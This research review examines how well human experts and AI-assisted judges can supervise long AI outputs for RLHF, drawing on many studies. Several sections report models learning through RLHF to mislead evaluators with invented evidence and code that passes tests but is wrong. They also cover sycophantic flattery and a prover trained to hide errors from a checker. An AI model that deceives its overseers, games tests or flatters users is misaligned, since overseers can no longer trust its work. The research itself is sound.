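| Experiment | Model and long-context test | Before DPO | Short preferences | Long preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 50.1 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
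| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, LongBench | 53.8 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench-Chat | 69.8 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, LongBench-Chat | 64.8 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, LongBench questions | 34.4 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, RULER questions | 44.0 | 56.6 | 62.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, LongBench v2 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 29.7 |

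In the first six rows, training on short preferences alone produced between 29% and 80% of the gain from training on long ones. On LongBench v2, whose texts are more varied and can exceed 128,000 words, it made the model worse. Ordinary long preferences hardly helped there either, though SoLoPO's combination reached 35.2. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the preferences differed in source as well as length, because a conventional reward model supplied the short ones and LongReward supplied the long ones.

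Zhang and colleagues also found that a mixture of short and long preferences beat long preferences alone in three of four comparisons. This supports Greenblatt's idea of adding long labels to short ones, although they did not test how few long labels would be enough.

### Does the scorer carry over?

Greenblatt's plan also needs a reward model that can score long material. The usual kind is a classifier, which outputs a number. Another kind is a generative judge, a language model that writes its verdict in words, often with an explanation.

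To test judges on long inputs, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, built Long-RewardBench from questions about long texts. Automatic comparison with a reference answer determined which response was better. In a first experiment with four generative judges, the best was nearly always right on questions about a single document of under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. A broader test showed large differences between judges:

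| Judge | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after long-context training | 65.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 73.9% |

Gemini and the larger Qwen model did better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. The longest questions may have been easier, so comparing judges at one length is safer than comparing one judge's scores across lengths. Con-J's 0.8% is far worse than guessing, probably because it rarely gave a usable verdict. Its context limit was 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy had already collapsed by 16,000. Tang and colleagues read the judges' outputs and found that some judges ignored the required format or the document, while others gave explanations that contradicted their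 verdicts.

They repaired much of this with up to 36 hours of training on eight GPUs. To get reliable training labels, they had a strong model judge the responses using only the important passages, and they then put the rest of the document back. Con-J's accuracy on short material hardly changed. They then used the repaired judge to choose the better of two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, and a model trained on the chosen answers improved. Short-context reward models did not provide useful supervision in the same test.

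*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on long answers instead of long inputs. The preferred answers average about 3,200 tokens, and on most tasks the scorer has to pick the best of four. A classifier with only 3 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. AI models made most of the reference judgements, with GPT-4o scoring the answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirming the winners. GPT-4o scored only 60.9% when asked to pick the best answer directly. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with a particular AI procedure. The mathematical questions are an exception, because the researchers could check those answers against known solutions.

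Huang and colleagues also planted about one false fact or harmful phrase per thousand tokens in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and put correct or harmless text in the same places in the comparison answers. GPT-4o became less accurate as the answers grew longer, and it was worst at detecting errors in the middle. The classifier they tested was less affected by length but was more accurate when the errors came near the end.

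They then trained both kinds of scorer on preference pairs of different lengths. The generative judges tended to improve with training on longer answers, while the classifiers did about equally well at every training length. Tang and colleagues report that strong classifiers were already accurate on Long-RewardBench and gained only about two points from long-context training. This is encouraging for Greenblatt's two-headed reward model, which is a classifier. But an 8,000-token answer is less than 1% of the length of a million-token trajectory. The judges in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

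### Finding information is not the same as behaving well

Most of these tests measure whether a model can find and use information in a long text, or whether a scorer can recognise when another model has done so. Expert labelling is also meant to make a model honest, careful and safe. A developer who teaches this with short examples wants the model to behave the same way after 500,000 tokens of work, when it may have an opportunity to hide a failed test or skip a tedious check.

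Xiong and colleagues report that their long-context models largely kept the safety performance of Llama 2. The long-context benchmarks for LongPO, SoLoPO, LongAlign and LongReward do not test safety. Huang and colleagues planted harmful content, but used stock phrases that a scorer could recognise from a sentence or two. Harm that results from a combination of ordinary-looking steps would be much harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues leave long-running conversations and agent histories to future work.

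Transfer may also be harder for honesty and effort over a long task, because no shorter version of the task can supply a target for them. A contract's notice period is the same whether the model reads the relevant page or all three hundred, so its answer from the single page can serve as a target for the full contract. But an expert who sees only the last ten steps of a trajectory may approve a report that the first ten steps would show to be false.

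The weak-to-strong experiments that Leike described in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* give a further reason not to rely on results from question answering. OpenAI trained a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then trained a larger model on the small model's labels for the other half. On ordinary language tasks, the larger model kept improving on the small one even with about ten thousand times as much pretraining compute, but at predicting preferences it improved almost no further as its size increased. Leike remarked that anyone who had seen only the language results would have expected much better results on preferences.

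He took this as some evidence that RLHF would stop scaling once models surpassed the people labelling their work. The experiments date from 2023, but *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* still raised the concern in 2026.

OpenAI's experiments varied the strength of the supervisor, not the length of the material, so they don't show that preferences fail to carry over to long work. A developer could test whether they do by training a reward model on short agent trajectories and comparing its scores with experts' judgements of a few hundred long ones. The test would exclude the hardest tasks, because experts can't judge them.

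## How reliable are experts who judge long outputs unaided?

Direct expert labelling is the standard that AI-assisted methods have to beat. Its reliability is hard to measure because, for most long outputs, there is nothing to check the experts' verdict against. So researchers usually check whether an expert gives the same verdict twice and whether a second expert agrees. Both checks can miss a mistake that every expert makes.

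### Checking summaries of whole books

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had recently read newly published books, nearly all of them novels. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 separate claims. For each claim, an annotator decided whether the book supported, partly supported or contradicted it, or whether there was no way to tell. Annotators could consult the full text and explained their verdicts, with quotations where they could find them.

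Checking the five summaries of one book took 10 to 11 hours and cost $200 to $250. The whole project cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. The cost is low partly because the pay was about $18 an hour, less than a tenth of the rate in Greenblatt's budget. As with *CLIPPER*, the price excludes the time spent reading, about six hours per book.

The labels held up well. In five of the books, 46 claims from the first summary an annotator checked had an equivalent in the last one, and the annotator gave both versions the same label every time. For two books, a second reader labelled 115 claims and agreed with the first on 91.3% of them, which is all but ten. Cohen's kappa was lower, at 0.621, because most claims were faithful and two annotators would often agree by luck. Kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement expected by chance p_e:

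κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Solving for p_e gives about 0.77, meaning the two readers would have agreed on about 77% of the claims by chance alone. Their actual agreement was a little over three fifths of the way from that level to 100%.

With about 24 claims per summary, this rate means the readers disagreed on roughly two claims in each. Annotators rated 9% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five summarisers, as less than fully faithful. Two careful readers therefore disagreed about as often as the best model of early 2024 made mistakes. If the same held for better models, one reader's labels would be a poor guide to which of them made fewer mistakes.

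Many of the errors were hard to check against a single passage. Of 205 unfaithful claims that were clear enough to classify, 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship and 32% misdescribed an event. Half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. For example, one summary described a mother confronting the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. This never happens in the book, but no single page shows that it doesn't. Kim and colleagues also found that the quotations annotators cited were often not enough for someone who hadn't read the book to judge the claim.

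Checking claims one at a time can't reveal what a summary leaves out, so the annotators also commented on each summary as a whole. They complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Kim and colleagues then tested models as checkers on 723 claims from seven books. The annotators had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

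| Checker and evidence supplied | F1 on unfaithful claims | F1 on faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the annotators' quotations | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Current models would probably do much better. But models were scored against the human labels, so a model that avoided an annotator's mistake would have lost marks.

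### How researchers usually collect human judgements

Many studies leave out details needed to judge their human labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate free-form text, all from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Among papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was three, and 23% of papers did not give it. The median study evaluated 170 samples. Only about half of the papers with several annotators reported how well the annotators agreed, and about half of all papers included the guidelines given to annotators. Payment details appeared in 29% of papers, and statistical measures such as confidence intervals appeared in 9%. No paper calculated in advance how many samples it would need.

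Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, even a brief one, so actual practice may be worse than these figures suggest. Without documentation, readers can't tell whether a judgement was reliable, though the judgement may still be right. Documentation matters more as researchers use human verdicts to decide whether AI judges can be trusted.

*LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on documents of about 5,000 words, also had three people rate each set of summaries. The 287 annotators had language-related degrees and rated about 1,000 sets in total. Each rater read the source document and its summaries, scored qualities such as coverage and readability, and gave an overall mark out of 10. The researchers then averaged the three raters' results. To limit any one person's influence, they allowed each annotator at most ten evaluations per model.

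Costa-jussà and colleagues expected even this length to strain people. From research on attention and reading speed, they estimated that mental effort peaks at around 2,500 words and that reading quality then declines. Their results support this indirectly. When summaries were a twentieth of the document's length, raters gave those by professional writers 6.61 on average, against 7.25 for GPT-4o-mini's. When summaries were a fifth of the length, the writers scored higher, with 7.78 against 7.52. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that if people struggle to write short summaries of long documents, they may also struggle to judge them.

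### Agreement depends on the question

Short texts can produce more disagreement than whole books. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English and psychology compare 60 pairs of AI-written stories, with each story 400 to 600 words long. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, though the fastest reader typically took under two minutes and the slowest about seven. For each pair, the students chose the better story on five qualities, such as authenticity and empathy, and overall. Two readers agreed 53.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.070.

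An earlier study using the same five qualities had reached an alpha of about 0.72, but its stories differed much more in quality. Agreement may therefore also be low in RLHF, where annotators often compare two answers from the same model. Some of the disagreement also seems to have been a matter of taste. The students' comments and voting patterns suggested that they weighted the five qualities differently, although seven readers are too few to be sure. All seven reported high confidence in their judgements.

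An AI judge was far more consistent on the same pairs, but this didn't show that it was accurate. It gave the higher total score to the newer "reasoning" model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students preferred that model's story 55% of the time. The judge also tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences.

Experts agree much more when they share a written standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges from expert advice, evaluated models' answers about the news. Senior practitioners explained how they assessed sample answers, and the company turned their reasoning into rules, which it revised until other experts could apply them consistently. Two experts who had not helped write the rules then labelled new cases. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on the type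 of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether the answer was politically neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned.

The company also compared an AI judge built on these rules with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that wrote their own rules without seeing any expert labels. The expert-guided judge also ran on Claude Code.

| Agreement with the experts | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
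|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources by quality (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by sourcing (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Expert guidance clearly helped, but the table makes the other judges look worse than they were. For example, the experts' rules counted all commercial content as a bad source, which an agent that had never seen the rules had to guess. The comparison therefore shows how well each judge matched one panel's standards. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that consensus is not the same as truth and that another panel might have set different targets. Even the guided judge matched the experts only loosely on whole answers, which are still far shorter than research reports or agent trajectories.

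### Errors that more labels do not remove

Suppose n experts score the same output, and write the score from expert i as

s_i = q + b + e_i

Here q is the score the output deserves, b is an error that all the experts share, and e_i is that expert's own random error, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If the random errors are independent, the average of the n scores has an expected squared error of

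b² + σ²/n

Three raters cut the random part to a third, and a hundred would nearly eliminate it. The systematic part, b², stays the same however many experts the developer hires. Agreement statistics measure only the random part. If every annotator misunderstands a contract clause in the same way, they will agree perfectly. The self-consistency test in *FABLES* has the same limitation, since an annotator who misremembers a scene will probably misremember it again five hours later.

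A reward model averages across outputs as well as raters. If experts sometimes click the wrong button, their mistakes are unrelated to the text's features and largely cancel out with enough labels, though some of this noise will remain with only 1,000. But if experts consistently overrate confident writing, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and each additional label will reinforce that pattern.

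Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. The RLHF objective that rewards high scores and charges a price τ for drifting from the original model has a known solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the trained model's behaviour. For example, the original model might be equally likely to give either of two equally good answers, while the reward model scores one 0.5 higher because it sounds confident. With τ = 0.1, the fully trained model gives the confident answer e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the other. Even if the confident answer should score 0.3 lower than the other, the model still gives it about seven times as often.

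*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biased preference data tilts the reward in this way and changes the model's behaviour. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident.

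### Training a model against human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it solved programming problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

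They trained the 7-billion-parameter models on three different rewards. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

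People then evaluated outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

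| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8 points for the experiment in the first row. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

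The evaluators tried as hard after RLHF as before. On the reading task they used their full three minutes for both models, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. But the outputs had changed. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests, and some faulty programs passed every test they ran. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

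Hiring more evaluators would not have solved this. Suppose each evaluator had the same independent chance of approving any given wrong answer, and a majority vote of three decided. With the task-specific reward, voting would reduce false approvals from 41% to about 37% before RLHF, but raise them from 65% to about 72% after RLHF. This is because a majority vote makes approval of a wrong answer more likely when each evaluator has a more than 50% chance of approving it.

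### Would more time have removed the effect?

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their experiment can't directly show whether more time would have helped the evaluators. For the reading questions, there is good reason to think it would have. Three minutes was too short for most people to read the passage even once, and the answer key came from groups of three to five people who read the same passages with no time limit, so people were able to answer the questions. But those groups did not face a model arguing for the wrong answer, so some of the effect might remain even with more time. With the programs, longer sessions would have allowed more tests, but evaluators would still have had to think of the cases where the code failed.

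Whether more time helps the people who supply training labels is a separate question. Those who gave the verdicts used for the task-specific reward had no time limit, but training on that reward still raised false approvals by 24 points. The reason seems to be the information available to the reward model.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that both reward models for the reading task scored an answer and its argument without seeing the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training to under 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. Training under these conditions could teach the model to argue persuasively but not to answer correctly.

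Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with these problems fixed and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could read the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. They then kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or prompt therefore also affected the original result.

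The replication covered only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluations, so it doesn't show how often people would have approved the new model's wrong answers. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect there. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They question how strongly it happens when developers train on paid annotators' judgements in a sound set-up.

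In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended the missing passage as realistic, arguing that people with limited time can't check a long reference text for every answer either. This is debatable as a defence of the experiment, since their paper had presented its set-up as standard practice, but it is hard to dispute as a description of very long outputs. An expert with ten hours for a million-token trajectory will leave about four fifths of it unread, and must judge the agent's account of that part by whether it sounds right, much as the reward model judged the arguments.

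## Does AI assistance make a human judge more accurate?

An expert who has time to read only a fifth of a trajectory could ask an AI system to answer questions about the rest or list the flaws it finds there. Alternatively, the developer could train the original model to produce work that is easier to check. These approaches might help, but they rely on a model that can overlook mistakes and invent them, so the expert has to decide when to believe it. The experiments below mostly use short tasks with known answers, so researchers can check whether the judge reached the right one.

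### Talking to the model

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the judge saw a multiple-choice question beside a chat window and could ask a 52-billion-parameter language model anything. The judge could also reset the conversation so that the model's earlier replies didn't affect its next answer. For the story questions, the model received the full text. Four judges per task answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

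| Who answered | Exam questions | Short stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone. On the exam questions, judges found it useful to ask about each option separately, resetting the conversation in between, and watch for contradictions. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text. This is promising for long documents because looking up a quotation takes seconds however long the document is. It helps less when the answer depends on something the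 document never says.

Judges learned the correct answer after each question, which people supervising real work would not. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the task.

### Written critiques

A judge who is given a written critique doesn't have to know what to ask. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), judges read passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, each with a short summary of one aspect of the passage, and listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some judges also saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

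Judges who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. To test whether the judges were just accepting false criticisms, the researchers also had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Judges found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the assisted judges' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted judges, so the extra flaws were about as genuine as the rest. However, most of the extra flaws were minor.

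RLHF usually asks people to choose between two answers rather than list flaws. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped with this choice, treating the combined verdict of five people as correct. Critiques written by people made a single judge more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only a small gain, within the noise. The researchers dropped the task because it needed so much labelling.

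OpenAI later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs by hand into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and tried to make sure that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

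Other contractors reviewed the code without AI help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

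Both models also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. The more points a critique raised, the more likely it was to include the real bug and also a false one. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

s + λn

where s is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much to favour longer critiques. Contractors who edited a draft from CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer inventions. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to filter out false claims.

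OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the result still suggests that human raters had missed real problems.

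A better critique is useful for RLHF only if it leads to a better verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested this with difficult programming problems. Judges saw two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers describe the results as "broadly negative". Leike, who had managed the team, was slightly more positive in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he called the result a "resounding 'maybe'". Judges did better on average with critiques, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

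The critic may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had sampled the model many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution. Leike hoped that a critic built on a better model would show a clearer effect. The main experiments also used short code, with answers averaging a few hundred tokens and no multi-file projects. A bug that arises from the interaction of distant parts of a program would be harder to find and explain.

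### Solutions trained to be easy to check

Judging is also easier if the answer itself is clear. For Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated two stages:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
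2. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier finds convincing. Its prompt assigns it either a helpful role, in which it should reach the right answer, or a sneaky role, in which it should reach a wrong one.

Each new verifier also trains on solutions from earlier provers, including wrong ones that fooled its predecessors. If v is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the prover's reward is

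- v, if v > 0 and the answer suits the role;
- −v, if v > 0 and the answer does not suit the role;
- −1, if v ≤ 0.

Training therefore rewards a convincing mistake in the sneaky role and penalizes it in the helpful one. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable with a much smaller verifier, and the solutions were hard to follow with one as large as the prover.

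To see whether this clarity carried over to people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The limit had to be short because the problems were easy. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

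A model trained only for correct answers solved even more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues call the performance given up for clarity a "legibility tax". Leike thought the model might avoid much of this tax by working out the answer privately and then writing a separate explanation. The team had not tried this.

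Contractors became worse at spotting errors made in the sneaky role as the training rounds went on, although the researchers warn that this result came from a pilot study that may have been flawed. The training makes a model's answers clearer when its role is to be correct, but it may also teach the model to hide mistakes in the sneaky role.

This method would be difficult to use for research reports or agent trajectories, because training needs a known answer for every problem. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that clarity learned on checkable problems would generalise to others, but they trained on only one kind of problem. The human test also resembles judging long work more than judging difficult work. The contractors could presumably have checked school mathematics given a few more minutes, so the test doesn't show whether clear writing helps people judge work beyond their own ability.

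### When the judge knows the AI is usually right

Bowman and colleagues found the clearest gain in accuracy so far. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed their data to see where the gain came from. On the exam questions, judges had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a second dataset, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would explain some of the difference. But the difference also fits a simple strategy in which judges gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

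A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose a person knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% means that

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If the person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, the expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, compared with an actual score of 75.4%. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, perhaps because judges could check the model's claims against the text.

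This kind of supervision will become less useful as models improve, because people will know fewer things that the models don't. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two studies in which most participants had little relevant knowledge. Every question had two possible answers and came from medicine, contract law, evidence law or Lojban, an artificial language. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

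The first study recruited 192 people online. Each guessed the answers to four questions, then discussed each question with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes, without using the internet. The instructions included strategies that had seemed to help Bowman's participants, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model. Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

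The second study gave its 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

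| Study | What the participant had | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Own knowledge only | 55% |
| First | Conversation with GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% |
| First | *GPT-3.5 alone* | *75%* |
| Second | Online research only (ten people) | 73% |
| Second | GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| Second | GPT-4's answer and research suggestions, then research | 73% |
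| Second | *GPT-4 alone* | *75%* |

No group was more accurate than it would have been by accepting every AI answer. In the first study, participants as a whole were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, at 71%. In the second, participants were about as accurate as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers, although answering all the questions at 20 minutes each would have taken them about 1,700 hours.

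The problem is partly arithmetic. Let m be the AI's accuracy, d the share of its wrong answers that the judge corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the judge fails to accept. With two possible answers, the judge's accuracy is

m(1 − f) + (1 − m)d

This is higher than m only if d/f > m/(1 − m). When the AI is right 75% of the time, the judge must therefore be more than 3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the judge must be more than 19 times as likely to do so.

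The first study fell short of this. GPT-3.5 was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in total, and participants gave the right answer in 72 of those cases, so d was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that f was about 18%, which gives a ratio of roughly two. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to make up for the right answers they rejected. Some of the 72 corrections also owed little to their judgement. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had noticed a contradiction in its replies, worked out the answer from them, or both.

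Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, makes it harder to reach the required ratio. In the second study, online research raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in GPT-4's reasoning. If a wrong argument contains five true statements and one false one, someone who checks three of the six will often find nothing wrong.

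The research suggestions gave no measurable benefit. Domain experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed some of the instructions.

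Showing participants arguments for both answers was more promising. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but participants who saw both arguments did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Accuracy on these questions matters because overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of supervision. A judge who always accepts the AI's answer will score 75% but never correct its mistakes, and training on those labels would only reinforce what the model already says.

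These studies tested mostly laypeople, on short questions and with simple forms of help, so they don't show that AI assistance is useless for experts. But an expert reviewing a leading model's work will also know that the model is usually right, and will often have seen its conclusion before starting to check.

### Time saved, better labels or just more confidence?

Saving time is a separate benefit from improving accuracy. In an early test by Saunders and colleagues, judges spent 6.3 minutes on each summary whether they saw eight critiques or none, but they reported 1.31 flaws per summary with critiques and 0.74 without, or one flaw every 4.8 minutes instead of every 8.5. Judges also compared two answers faster with critiques.

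AI assistance could save far more time on long outputs. A critique that points to the one bad step in a 65,000-token trajectory could spare the judge several hours of reading. But a judge who reads only the steps the critic flagged can't notice errors the critic missed. Judges could read the material in all of these experiments in under an hour, so none of the experiments measured how often judges would miss errors this way.

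With the model's help, the average confidence of participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions. Some of that increase was justified, because their accuracy also rose, from 57% to 75%. But when an answer from their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would still train on many errors.

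It is harder to say whether assistance improves an expert's labels, because few of these studies included an unaided expert. Bowman and colleagues report expert scores, but these are estimates from earlier work. McAleese and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They compared experienced programmers with and without CriticGPT and found that the assisted reviews were more thorough, but the programmers lacked specialist knowledge for some of the code. Recchia and colleagues used experts to check the questions and answers, but not as judges.

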